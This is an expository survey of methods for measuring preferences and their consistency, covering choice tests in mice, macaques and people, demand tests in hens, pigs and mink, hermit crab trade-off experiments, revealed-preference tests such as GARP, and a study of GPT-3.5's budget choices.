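Pfefferle and colleagues tried the whole procedure on three species. People saw all 21 pairs from a set of seven pictures and chose the picture in each pair that evoked more positive feelings. One set included pictures that other people had earlier rated very far apart, such as a lake and a boy holding a gun, while the ratings in a second set were closer together. Six macaques had 15 minutes with each pair from five liquids: grape juice, banana juice, water, salt water and bitter quinine. Eleven mice, each carrying an identity chip, had 24 hours with each pair, and the team counted visits in which a mouse licked the spout. The animals were given every pair twice, with the sides switched the second time.

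The team fitted worths to the choices and added two checks. The intransitivity ratio is the percentage of circular triples within each individual's choices. The consensus error measures disagreement between individuals. It is 0 if everyone makes the same choice in every pair and 100 if every pair splits the group in half.

| Subjects and options | Consensus error | Intransitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|
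| 25 people, varied pictures | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| 16 other people, same pictures, two years later | 24.4% | 0% |
| 48 people, similar pictures | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| 6 macaques, varied liquids | 20.0% | 0% |
| 11 mice, varied liquids | 16.4% | 0% |
| 11 mice, similar liquids | 85.5% | 31.8% |

When the options differed widely, circular choices almost disappeared. The mice's worths for the varied liquids were 0.52 for almond milk, 0.30 for apple juice, 0.15 for water, 0.02 for dilute acid and 0.01 for quinine. People's worths for the varied pictures had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the earlier ratings, which is some evidence that forced choices and ratings measure the same thing.

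The people who saw similar pictures disagreed with one another a great deal, but very few of their triples were circular, so most of them had a ranking of their own that the group's scale didn't show. The mice given similar liquids (two weak sugar solutions, water, weak salt water and dilute acid) disagreed with one another, and their individual choices were also inconsistent. They ranked the weaker sugar solution above the sweeter one.

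The 11 mice had 10 triples each, so 31.8 per cent means that 35 of the 110 triples were circular. Mice choosing at random would average 27 or 28, and would reach 35 about 6 per cent of the time, so the result gives no sign that these mice had a ranking. Ties may have raised the figure. When the team counted a preference only if a mouse favoured one liquid by more than 65 per cent, and treated everything else as a tie, the ratio rose to 54.5 per cent. Five options without ties can't produce more than 50 per cent, so the software must count some triples with ties as circular. Besides using different liquids, the two mouse tests differed in the age of the mice, which were seven months old in one and 14 months in the other, and in the first the mice could drink only at set hours.

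The same software produced similar results with objects. Hobbiesiefken, Urmersbach and colleagues (2023), in *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice*, put two items in a pair of linked cages, swapped them after 23 hours, and recorded where each of 12 mice spent more time over 46 hours. The intransitivity ratio was 13.3 per cent for foraging toys, 28.3 per cent for climbing structures and 25 per cent for houses. Only the choices between toys were clearly more consistent than chance, and mainly one toy stood out, a lattice ball stuffed with paper and millet that about 10 of the 12 mice preferred in an average pairing. This may not have been a preference for foraging, because the mice used the paper to build nests.

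Hobbiesiefken and colleagues think the houses were too similar in value to produce a clear order. The scoring makes this worse, since a mouse that spends 51 per cent of its time with one house counts as preferring it. A few such near-ties can easily produce circular preferences. The mice also lived in groups of four, and any two mice in a group spent about 70 per cent of the time in the same cage. They rarely followed each other directly through the tube, but a shared nest could still have drawn all four to one side, whichever house was there.

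### Finding rewards for people who cannot say what they want

Therapists who work with people with severe intellectual disabilities often need to know what a person likes, for example to reward them for learning a skill. Wayne Fisher and colleagues published a paired method for this in 1992. The therapist puts two items, such as a snack and a toy, in front of the person, who gets whichever one they reach for. The therapist blocks attempts to take both. If the person reaches for neither, the therapist lets them try each item and offers the pair again. Each item is paired with every other, which takes 120 pairs for 16 items. An item's score is the percentage of times the person chose it when it was offered.

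In an older method, researchers offered one item at a time and recorded whether the person approached it. Some people approached nearly everything, so the results hardly distinguished between the items. Fisher's team compared this method with the paired test by offering items as rewards for simple behaviour, such as sitting in a particular chair. People generally did more of the behaviour for items that had scored highly in the paired test than for items that had scored highly only when offered alone.

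This checks construct validity, which the mouse studies do not do, because it uses the scale to predict something other than more choices of the same kind. But an item that wins every pairing may still do little as a reward if the whole list is unappealing, and even the item that always loses may work well when nothing better is on offer. Animal trainers use preference tests for the same purpose, and Turner and colleagues found that trainers tested food most often.

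### Tversky's gambles

The circles in the mouse data seem to result from near-indifference. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce circles that people would repeat reliably. The first of his five gambles offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc.

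Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize. Between the first and last gambles, where the difference was too large to ignore, he expected them to choose the better odds, making their preferences circular. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and showed them every pair 20 times over five weeks. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

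One student chose each gamble over the next between 75 and 85 per cent of the time, but chose the last over the first 85 per cent of the time. If preferring a gamble means choosing it on more than half the trials, six of the eight students had circular preferences, and Tversky calculated that chance was an unlikely explanation for five of them. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

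Regenwetter and colleagues object to the majority rule. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at the closest of three places, A, B and C. From the first building, her ranking is A, B, C; from the second, B, C, A; and from the third, C, A, B. Over the three days she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking is consistent on any given day.

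A mixture of rankings like hers can't produce just any pattern, however. It has to satisfy the triangle inequality,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

for every three options. The professor just meets it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The student described above exceeded it, with a worst result of 1.15, but with only 20 trials per pair an excess of 0.15 could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation in just one of Tversky's eight students, whose worst result was 1.35. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, adding a second set of money gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals. One student violated the inequality significantly, in both money sets, and nobody did with the other prizes.

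The model in this reply assumes that people choose according to a proper ranking every time and that the ranking changes. It does not allow for careless answers, so the summary sometimes given of the reply, "the circles were noise", is misleading. If the model is right, Tversky's students had coherent preferences at each moment, but those preferences were not stable over time.

Later analyses partly support Tversky. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed his data and four replications, comparing models in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in the chance of winning. For 35 per cent of the 116 participants, the data strongly supported a model with circular majorities, and for 23 per cent they supported one that also breaks the triangle inequality. In four of the studies, the team could predict which participants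 would have circular majorities from their other choices. The analysis supported such a model for 20 of the 29 people they had identified this way, and for 5 of the 31 others they tested.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to test whether circles come from noise. People tend to choose slowly when they are close to indifferent, so circles that come from noise should usually include a slow choice. But the share of circular majorities that consisted entirely of fast choices averaged 54 per cent in one data set and 90 per cent in the other. This simple test would fail if participants clicked quickly out of boredom, but a more formal version also found circles that the team says no mixture of rankings and noise can explain. One of the data sets is also among the five that Ranyard and colleagues used, so the results are not fully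 independent. Still, they make it likely that a minority of people have repeatable circular preferences among gambles designed to produce them. They don't suggest that such circles are common elsewhere, which Tversky never claimed.

### Indifference and refusal

Tversky did not let his students say they had no preference. Regenwetter and colleagues think this was a mistake, because some of the gambles were close enough for indifference to be reasonable. Even without a position bias, an even split between two options can come from indifference or from a ranking that keeps changing, and the two may look identical.

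One remedy is to add a "no preference" answer and a model that allows for it. In Roger Davidson's version of Bradley-Terry, from 1970, the chance of a tie is

ν√(w_i w_j) / (w_i + w_j + ν√(w_i w_j)),

where ν reflects how readily the subject declares ties. If ν is 1, a subject will call two equally good options a tie a third of the time, and ties become rarer as the options move apart. The drawback is that "no preference" is also the easiest answer for someone who would rather not think about the question.

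Refusal is harder to detect, since a subject can appear to choose without doing so. Pfefferle and colleagues describe mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-maze with one drink in each arm, the mice visited both arms equally and rarely drank anything. An experimenter who recorded only the turns would have concluded that the mice liked the two drinks equally.

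A Bradley-Terry scale has no zero point. Because the worths always add up to 1, three delicious drinks and three foul ones can produce identical scales. Including a familiar, fairly neutral option helps. The macaques ranked both juices above water and quinine below it, so their scale shows more than the order in which they preferred the drinks. But water is not neutral to a thirsty animal, and the macaques had gone without it for three hours before each test.

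## Tests in which the animal pays a cost

Researchers measure how strongly an animal wants something by making it endure hunger, effort, time or pain to get it, and then increasing the amount required. A hen that slightly prefers litter to bare wire will stop working for litter sooner than one that badly wants it.

The simplest test is whether the animal will learn a task to get what it prefers, such as pecking a key to enter a cage with litter. Fraser and Matthews point out that an animal that does so must want the reward more than trivially. However, the test doesn't measure how strongly the animal wants one reward compared with another.

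### Measuring litter in hours of hunger

In 1983 Dawkins proposed measuring a poorly understood preference against a well understood one, a method known as titration. She trained hens to choose between two cages, one with litter but no food and the other with food but no litter, and tested them after 0, 3 or 12 hours without food. Hens should be more willing to give up the litter as they get hungrier, so at some level of hunger they should want the two equally. The results suggested that after three hours without food, the hens wanted to dust-bathe in the litter about as much as they wanted to eat.

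This estimate is rough because it rests on only three levels of hunger, and it would presumably change with how recently a hen had dust-bathed. Hours without food are also hard to interpret as a unit. *Operant animal welfare* (Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor, 2008), a review of tests in which animals work for rewards, cites an experiment in which hens worked as hard for a nest box as they did for food after 20 hours without food. Together with Dawkins's result, this suggests that hens want a nest more than litter. We can't conclude that they want it about seven times as much, because hunger may not grow evenly by the hour and the two experiments used different tasks.

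### Prices and elasticity

Experimenters can also vary how much work an animal must do for a reward. In *Environmental requirements of pigs measured by behavioural demand functions*, Matthews and Ladewig (1994) let pigs press a plate with their noses for food, for contact with another pig, or simply to make a door open. They raised the number of presses required for each reward in steps from 1 to 30. As the requirement rose, the pigs pressed more for food and got a fairly constant amount of it. They got less contact with other pigs, and demand fell most steeply for opening the door.

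A graph of the amount an animal takes at each price is a demand curve. Its steepness is the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount taken for a one per cent change in price. Between two prices P₁ and P₂, at which the animal takes the amounts Q₁ and Q₂, the elasticity is

E = ln(Q₂/Q₁) / ln(P₂/P₁),

which is the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic.

Suppose a pig earns 20 rewards a day at one press each, and the number of presses required then doubles to two. If it now earns 18 rewards, it presses 36 times a day, and the elasticity is ln(0.9)/ln(2), or about −0.15. If it earns only 8, it presses 16 times, and the elasticity is about −1.3. At an elasticity of exactly −1, it would still press 20 times a day. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is below −1. Goods with inelastic demand are sometimes called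 necessities, and goods with elastic demand luxuries.

The elasticity can change along the demand curve. Bak Jensen, Munksgaard and colleagues (2004) used a strap to keep heifers standing for several hours, then let them press a panel for a chance to lie down. The number of rewards the heifers earned fell in a straight line as the number of presses required per reward rose, and the elasticity is different at every point on such a line. For example, if a heifer earned 20 rewards minus 0.4 for each press required, she would earn 16 rewards at 10 presses per reward, 10 at 25, and 4 at 40, with elasticities of −0.25, −1 and −4. An experimenter could therefore class lying down as a necessity after testing only low press requirements, or as a luxury after testing only high ones.

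### Obstacles, short days and the highest price

*Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* lists things other than pressing a plate that animals have done to reach something, including squeezing through a narrow gap, walking through water and running over an electric grid. Patterson-Kane and colleagues describe an experiment in which hens could enter several cages. When the experimenter narrowed the entrances, the hens spent less time on grass and near other hens, but as much time as before with food, a nest, a perch and wood chips.

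Dawkins instead limited the time hens had with food and litter. Her hens spent 2, 4 or 8 hours a day in two joined cages, one with food and water and the other with litter, and had neither food nor litter for the rest of the day. They spent considerable time in the litter when they had eight hours, but cut that time in order to eat when they had only two. Economists would call this a fall in income, because the hens had less time to spend but neither option became harder to get. Income elasticity measures how much an animal cuts its use of something when its income falls.

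A third approach is to record the most effort an animal will make to reach something, the equivalent of what economists call a reservation price. *Broiler Chicks' Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts of Soiling* reports that chicks pushed doors weighing, on average, 30 per cent of their body weight to reach feed and 22 or 23 per cent to reach any of four kinds of bedding. The chicks wanted the bedding less than the feed, but the test found no difference between the beddings. The feed figure varied very little, which may mean that most chicks had pushed the heaviest door available. If so, they might have pushed heavier ones, and the test understates how much they wanted the feed.

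### Mink and swimming water

The best-known experiment of this kind studied mink on fur farms, which live in wire cages with a nest box but nowhere to swim. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough gave each of 16 mink an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six of these each held something different: a pool of water 20 cm deep, a raised platform, objects such as traffic cones that changed daily, a second nest of hay, toys to chew, and a plastic tunnel. The seventh was empty, to show how hard the mink would work merely for extra space. Each compartment had a one-way door, which the team left unweighted for a week and then weighted more heavily each week, up to 1.25 kg.

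They calculated the value of each compartment in four ways:

- The elasticity of demand, from the number of visits at each door weight.
- The highest price each mink paid.
- The total weight the mink pushed over the six weeks.
- The consumer surplus, which is the difference between what an animal would have paid for its visits and what it did pay.

The pool came first on all four measures. The mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to reach it than to reach the hay nest, which came second, according to Milius's news report *Consumer survey*. A test that recorded only time could have missed this preference, because in two other studies mink with a bath were in or around it in 1.4 per cent of observations.

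Next, the team denied 14 of the mink access to one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. It rose by 50 per cent when they had no food and by 34 per cent when they had no pool, but did not rise when the team blocked the hay nest or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues concluded that the responses to losing the pool and losing food were indistinguishable. But the test statistic in their manuscript, 2.47, would normally indicate a significant difference with 14 animals, so either the figure or the conclusion seems to contain an error. The rise in cortisol may also partly reflect exertion, because the hormone helps to fuel activity and the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool also became the most active.

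Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, including Cooper from the original team, reviewed the evidence on mink and water in *To swim or not to swim* (2008). They report that a later experiment found no significant rise in cortisol when mink lost access to a bath, although the animals scrabbled to get in. They suggest that a blocked door may be stressful whatever is behind it. This can't fully explain the original result, because blocking the nest and the empty compartment had no such effect. Another possibility is that mink like to drink from the bath and were short of water without it. But thirst doesn't explain why they worked to enter, since in another experiment mink with a bowl of water always available still worked for a swim.

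In one study, 14 of the 40 mink that had a bath never entered it. Other researchers found that mink's demand for a running wheel was about as inelastic as their demand for swimming water. Vinke and colleagues conclude that swimming is probably not an innate need, and that a pool creates the desire to use it. Mason and colleagues' mink came from farms without open water, but they had two days to explore every compartment before testing began, according to a 2025 review of fur-animal welfare. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most mink familiar with a pool want it badly, but weaker evidence that mink that have never seen one feel frustrated without it.

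### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

In a motivational trade-off test, the animal may have to put up with something unpleasant to keep what it has, rather than to get something, as in the tests so far. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and hardly ever leave one without another to move into. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel wired shells so they could shock the crab inside. They wanted to know whether crabs respond to a shock purely by reflex or weigh it against other things they want, as an animal in pain would be expected to.

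In one experiment, hermit crabs received electric shocks that grew stronger every two seconds. Some crabs occupied shells of a species they prefer, and others occupied a less preferred kind. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reports that crabs left the less preferred shells at an average of 15.0 volts and the preferred shells at 17.7. The kind of shell did not affect the voltage at which the crabs first flinched, according to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, so flinching looked like a reflex.

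Elwood and Appel (2009) then gave crabs ten equal shocks of 8 volts. Far fewer left their shells, but again more left the less popular shells. When offered a new shell, the crabs that had stayed approached it sooner, inspected it less and were more likely to move in than crabs that had received no shocks. Similar effects appeared a day later in a further experiment. In another, 41 per cent of crabs abandoned their shells when the water smelled of a predator, compared with 80 per cent when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95 per cent in plain water.

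A fixed reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell or the smell of the water. A simple mechanism that is harder to trigger when the shell is good could produce some of these results, but it would not easily explain why crabs treated new shells differently the next day. Elwood considers the trade-offs consistent with pain but not proof of it. Voltage is also a poor unit of value, since nobody knows whether an 18-volt shock is slightly or much worse for a crab than a 15-volt one. Researchers have since adapted the design for language models, using points instead of shocks.

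### What can distort the price

The task has to suit the reward. Pecking a key to enlarge a cage, as the hens did, is a poor match, and opening a door can be one too. Patterson-Kane and colleagues describe sows that had to open a door to reach a room with an earth floor. Sows usually prefer to give birth on earth, and these kept opening the door to reach it, but they gave birth on concrete just as often. Perhaps a room behind a door seemed less safe to them. A narrow or steep passage would also take effort, without the risk of shutting the animal out.

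Results can also depend on whether the animal can see what it is working for. Hens did not treat litter as a necessity in Dawkins's experiments, but Matthews, Temple and Foster (1994), in *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions*, found that hens worked as readily for peat litter as for food. One likely reason is that hens tend to work little for litter they can't see. Some researchers take this to mean that hens don't miss litter when it is out of sight. Patterson-Kane and colleagues reply that the hens may still suffer from having too little to do.

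Demand for one thing depends on what else is available. Two goods are substitutes if an animal takes more of one when the other becomes harder to get, and complements if it takes less of both. A rat can't live without water, yet its demand for water from one spout will be very elastic if a second spout takes less work. Sørensen, Ladewig and colleagues (2004), in *Using the cross point of demand functions to assess animal priorities*, developed a way to measure substitution in rats. The rats worked for distilled water and for bitter quinine water, first separately and then with both on offer. In mink, swimming water and a running wheel do not seem to be substitutes. When one became harder to get, the animals did not use the other more, even when it took no work to reach. Company and straw may be complements for pigs, which use straw less when they are alone.

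Free access outside the test has a similar effect. If a pig gets a meal at the end of each session, it can stop pressing when each reward takes more presses and wait for the meal. Researchers call this an open economy. In a closed economy, like that of the mink, the animal gets the resource only by working for it. Animals also work more for a resource after going without it. In a study by Bak Jensen and colleagues, heifers earned more chances to lie down after two six-hour periods of standing than after two three-hour periods.

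The length of each reward also affects the result. After the longer periods of standing, the heifers earned more rewards when each reward was 10 minutes of lying down than when it was 20. If a heifer earned 12 short rewards or 8 long ones, she would lie down for 120 or 160 minutes. She would therefore seem to want rest more with short rewards if the experimenter counted rewards, but more with long ones if the experimenter counted minutes. Very short rewards may be worth little to an animal. Rabbits did little work for three minutes in a larger cage, but we can infer little from this about how they would value living in one.

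Letting the animal decide how long to stay avoids interrupting it but can make the number of visits misleading. Cooper and Mason report in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* that when access becomes harder, animals often make fewer but longer visits and use the resource more intensely. A researcher who counted only a mink's visits could then conclude that its demand for swimming had fallen when it was swimming as much as ever.

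*The use of demand functions to assess behavioural priorities in farm animals* (Jensen, Pedersen and Ladewig, 2004) reviews experiments on social isolation, deprivation and reward length. It concludes that elasticity can still show the relative importance of different behaviours, as long as researchers check whether the set-up distorts it.

### Choosing a measure

Even perfect data can produce different rankings, depending on the measure used. Suppose a mink will push a door weighing up to 1.25 kg for its first swim of the day, up to 0.75 kg for a second and up to 0.25 kg for a third. It will also push up to 1.25 kg to visit a nest once a day, but never wants a second visit. Swimming and the nest rank equally by the heaviest door the mink will push, but swimming ranks higher by the number of visits the mink makes when the door weighs 0.25 kg.

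The pool and the nest rank equally by the heaviest door the mink will push to reach them, which is 1.25 kg for both. The nest ranks first by elasticity, because visits to it do not fall as the door weight rises from 0.25 to 1.25 kg, while swims fall from three to one, an elasticity of −0.68. The pool ranks first by consumer surplus. If the doors weigh nothing, the mink gets three swims for which it would have pushed a total of 1.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 2.25 kg, and one nest visit for which it would have pushed 1.25 kg.

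Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, argue for consumer surplus over price elasticity. Elasticity ignores how much an animal must spend to maintain its consumption. It also tends not to distinguish between an animal defending a preferred amount and one that has had enough, which is why the nest does so well in the example. And it assumes that a single number can describe each resource, which the heifers' straight-line demand contradicts. Kirkden and colleagues concede that neither measure allows for the effect of income. If an animal has limited energy, a higher price for one thing leaves it with less for everything else.

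Cooper and Mason prefer the highest price paid, because it is simple to record and does not depend on how an animal divides its time into visits. However, it does not distinguish something an animal wants once a day from something it wants all the time. Doughty, Ferguson and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing feeding motivation in sheep using different behavioural demand models and measures*, still considered it unclear which measure was best. The choice matters little when all the measures agree, as they did in ranking the pool first for the mink.

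None of these measures provides an absolute standard, since the number of times an animal presses a lever depends on how stiff the lever is and how long the session lasts. Researchers therefore include, for comparison, something they know the animal values and something they expect it not to value. *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate* describes a test in which ten cows pushed a weighted gate to reach a mechanical brush, fresh feed or an empty space. The cows worked for the brush first and again at the end, to check whether their effort changed during the experiment. If an animal works about as hard for something as it does for feed or for an empty space, the result is easy to interpret. Patterson-Kane and colleagues note that many results fall in between, and that nobody has a clear way to say how much an intermediate level of effort matters.

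Tests that make an animal work for a resource remain rare, at least in cattle. Emma Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring motivations and preferences in dairy cattle*, found 345 relevant papers containing 567 assessments. Researchers had used demand methods, such as measuring elasticity or the most work an animal will do for a resource, in 1 per cent of preference assessments and 5 per cent of motivation assessments. Simple choice tests made up 80 per cent of the preference assessments. The demand studies also used fewer animals on average, which the team attributes to their complexity. Small samples are a particular drawback in these studies because animals tend to differ greatly in how hard they work.

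### Working for food that is free

Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available, which researchers call contrafreeloading. This conflicts with the assumption behind all these methods that animals would rather avoid work. *What do animals want?* (Franks, 2019) cites decades of such findings in many species as evidence that animals value effort and learning. Pressing a lever may interest a captive animal that has little else to do.

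If an animal enjoys the task itself, it may make the first few presses for their own sake, so they are weak evidence of how much it values the reward. This problem should shrink as more presses are required, since the animal is unlikely to still enjoy the task at 30 presses a time. A control such as the mink's empty compartment also helps, because any pleasure in pushing doors should apply to all the compartments equally.

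Franks also argues that these tests require an animal to learn, explore and choose, so the experimenter can't easily measure what those activities are worth to an animal that otherwise has no opportunity for them. Conditioned place preference makes fewer of these demands, because the animal chooses only at the end.

### Wanting and benefit

Dawkins (1990) argues in *From an animal's point of view* that withholding something for which an animal shows inelastic demand is very likely to make the animal suffer. On this view, zoos, farms and laboratories should provide such things first. This is a reasonable starting point, but Patterson-Kane and colleagues point out that researchers have not properly tested the assumption that animals are better off with what they work hardest for.

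There are clear exceptions. Male Siamese fighting fish will work to see a mirror, then display aggressively at it. Rats and other animals will work for a running wheel, but those on a very restricted diet may run so much that they lose a dangerous amount of weight. What an animal wants can also depend on its living conditions. Franks describes experiments in which rats were strongly motivated to take opioids, but in later experiments, rats in complex housing with companions avoided them. A demand curve from the first group would have made the drug look like a necessity, even though those rats may have needed better housing instead.

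In the trap-nests described earlier, the hen faces confinement only after she has laid, and Duncan cited growing evidence that animals prefer an immediate reward to an equal or larger one later. Her willingness to enter therefore doesn't show that she would accept the confinement if it came first. A weighted door avoids this problem because the animal has to push it before getting the reward.

Animals can also fail to want what is good for them. Franks cites an experiment that found no evidence that pigs would work for a rubber mat, although earlier work had shown that the mats make them more comfortable. Many fish swim away from water polluted with copper, but generally do not avoid phenol or selenium, even at concentrations that seriously injure or kill them. Fraser and Matthews presume that these fish never evolved the ability to detect those poisons. If so, even a careful test of a fish's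 demand for clean water would find that it makes no effort to escape them.

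## Budget choices and the economic test of consistency

Economists can give a subject a budget to divide between several goods, change the prices many times, and check whether one ranking could explain all the purchases. The check doesn't require assuming which goods the subject likes, so researchers have used it on people, rats, monkeys and language models.

### From Samuelson's axiom to Afriat's theorem

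Suppose a subject has 10 coins. Good A costs 1 coin and good B costs 2, and the subject spends all 10 coins on 2 of A and 4 of B. The prices then swap, and it spends 10 coins on 4 of A and 2 of B. At the first prices, the second bundle would have cost only 8 coins, so a subject that wants more rather than less must prefer the first bundle. At the second prices, the first bundle would have cost only 8, so the subject must prefer the second, and no ranking fits both choices.

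Samuelson's weak axiom of 1938 rules out a pair of choices like this. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition in 1950 to chains of choices. Chains matter because purchases can conflict even when no two of them do. Suppose a shopper spends £4 a day on two of three snacks:

| Day | Price of apple, bun, coffee | Buys for £4 | Could have bought for £3 |
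|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1, £2, £3 | apple and coffee | apple and bun |
| Tuesday | £3, £1, £2 | apple and bun | bun and coffee |
| Wednesday | £2, £3, £1 | bun and coffee | apple and coffee |

On each day the remaining pair cost £5, which was too much, so no two days' choices contradict each other, but the three choices together form a circle. With only two goods, any circle includes two purchases that directly contradict each other.

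The modern condition is GARP. Write x_t for the bundle the subject bought at prices p_t, and p_t·x for what any bundle x would have cost at those prices. The subject directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if

p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t,

meaning that x_s cost no more than what it bought. GARP requires that if the choices reveal a preference for x_t over x_s, directly or through a chain, then

p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s.

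In words, x_t must not have been cheaper than x_s when the subject bought x_s. The two bundles may have cost the same, since the subject could be indifferent between them.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if they all maximise some continuous, increasing and concave utility function. Hal Varian set out practical ways to test this in 1982. Afriat's proof turns the question into simple inequalities. The researcher looks for a utility u_t for each purchase and a positive number λ_t, the value of an extra coin at the time, such that for every pair of purchases

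u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

Another bundle can therefore be better than the chosen one only if it cost more, and by at most the value of the extra coins. For the subject with 10 coins, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because the theorem holds in both directions, if a subject passes the test, no further test of the same choices could show it to be irrational in this sense. But many utility functions may fit the same purchases, so passing does not show which one, if any, guides the subject.

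### How large the contradictions are

Most people fail a strict test with many budgets. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found that only 13 per cent of people in a portfolio experiment had no GARP violations, and that the median was 10 violations. Everyone who violated GARP had at least one pair of purchases that conflicted directly, so checking longer chains of purchases identified no one else. Counting violations can exaggerate how inconsistent someone is, however, since one careless purchase may conflict with many others.

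Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures the size of the contradictions instead. The researcher treats a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the subject spent:

p_t·x_s ≤ e × p_t·x_t.

Lowering e discards comparisons between bundles that cost nearly the same. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example with 10 coins, the rejected bundle cost 8 each time. If e is 0.9, the limit is 9 coins, both rejected bundles are still under it, and the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, both cost exactly the limit, and the choices satisfy GARP because the subject could be indifferent between the bundles. The index is therefore 0.80. For the shopper with the snacks, it is 0.75.

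The economist Federico Echenique has questioned the common interpretation that an index of 0.80 means the subject wasted 20 per cent of its budget. The index also depends on which rejected bundle in each circle came closest to costing the whole budget. If one rejected bundle had cost 8 coins and the other 9.90, the index would be 0.99. If the other had cost exactly 10, the index would be 1, although the choices would still violate GARP. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range and the subject spends its whole budget.

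Other measures are based on the profit a trader could make from the subject's inconsistent choices. A trader who knew the subject's habits could buy each bundle at the prices where it costs 8 coins and sell it to the subject at the prices where the subject pays 10. The trader would make a profit of 4 coins on sales of 20, much like the dealer who exploits the stamp collector. These measures are positive exactly when GARP fails, but a tiny change in one purchase can make them jump.

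### Whether a random chooser would fail

Passing a GARP test is weak evidence of consistent preferences if almost any subject would pass. For example, if a researcher changes the subject's budget but never the prices, the budget lines never cross, so a subject that spends everything can't violate GARP, whatever it buys.

In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed checking how demanding a GARP test is by simulating subjects who pick a random point on each budget line and counting how many fail it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, found that 99.9 per cent of random choosers would violate GARP on their 25 budgets, so their test was demanding by this standard.

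Bronars's check only rules out random choice. A subject that always spends half its money on each good passes GARP perfectly, because its purchases maximise the product of the two amounts. A subject also passes if it always spends everything on the cheaper good, or always spends everything on the good mentioned first. Researchers therefore need to look at what the subject bought as well as its score.

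### People, rats and monkeys

Syngjoo Choi and colleagues designed the format that many later studies use. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007), 93 people each made 50 choices by clicking on a budget line on a screen. Each point on the line divided their money between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi and other colleagues gave 25 such choices to 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel, whose consistency index averaged 0.881.

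In the Dutch study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the index also had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after the team adjusted for differences such as income and education. Consistent choices may help people build wealth, or something the team did not measure may lead to both. Either way, the association suggests that the index reflects more than how people use a mouse.

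In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (1975), John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues gave rats a fixed number of lever presses a day to divide between root beer and Collins mix, a sweet-and-sour drink. They changed the prices by changing how much drink each press delivered. They also adjusted the number of presses so that a rat had just enough to get its old combination of drinks.

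This adjustment makes the experiment a test of the weak axiom. If a rat bought more of the drink that had become more expensive, it would be choosing a combination that it had passed up before the change, when it could have had that combination for less. The rats generally moved towards the cheaper drink, as the axiom requires.

In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) tested consistency without using prices. They repeatedly offered rhesus monkeys choices between bundles of two liquids and measured how much of one liquid a monkey would give up for more of the other. The monkeys' preferences were transitive and satisfied the weak axiom when the team changed the number of options. The monkeys did not choose the same bundle every time, so these results describe how often they chose each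 one.

### Language models with a budget

Chen and colleagues were the first to give the test to a language model, the long-superseded GPT-3.5. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. The team used four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for someone else, and meat and tomatoes. They ran the test 100 times with each pair and gave the same tasks to people in the United States. They then reworded the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", and in another version offered 11 fixed options instead of a free choice. The table gives the average index.

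| Type of choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the original format, but its scores fell when the prices were reworded, even though the budgets stayed the same. People's scores also fell in the other formats, though by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the price format was unfamiliar, the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that split its points equally every time would have scored 1.

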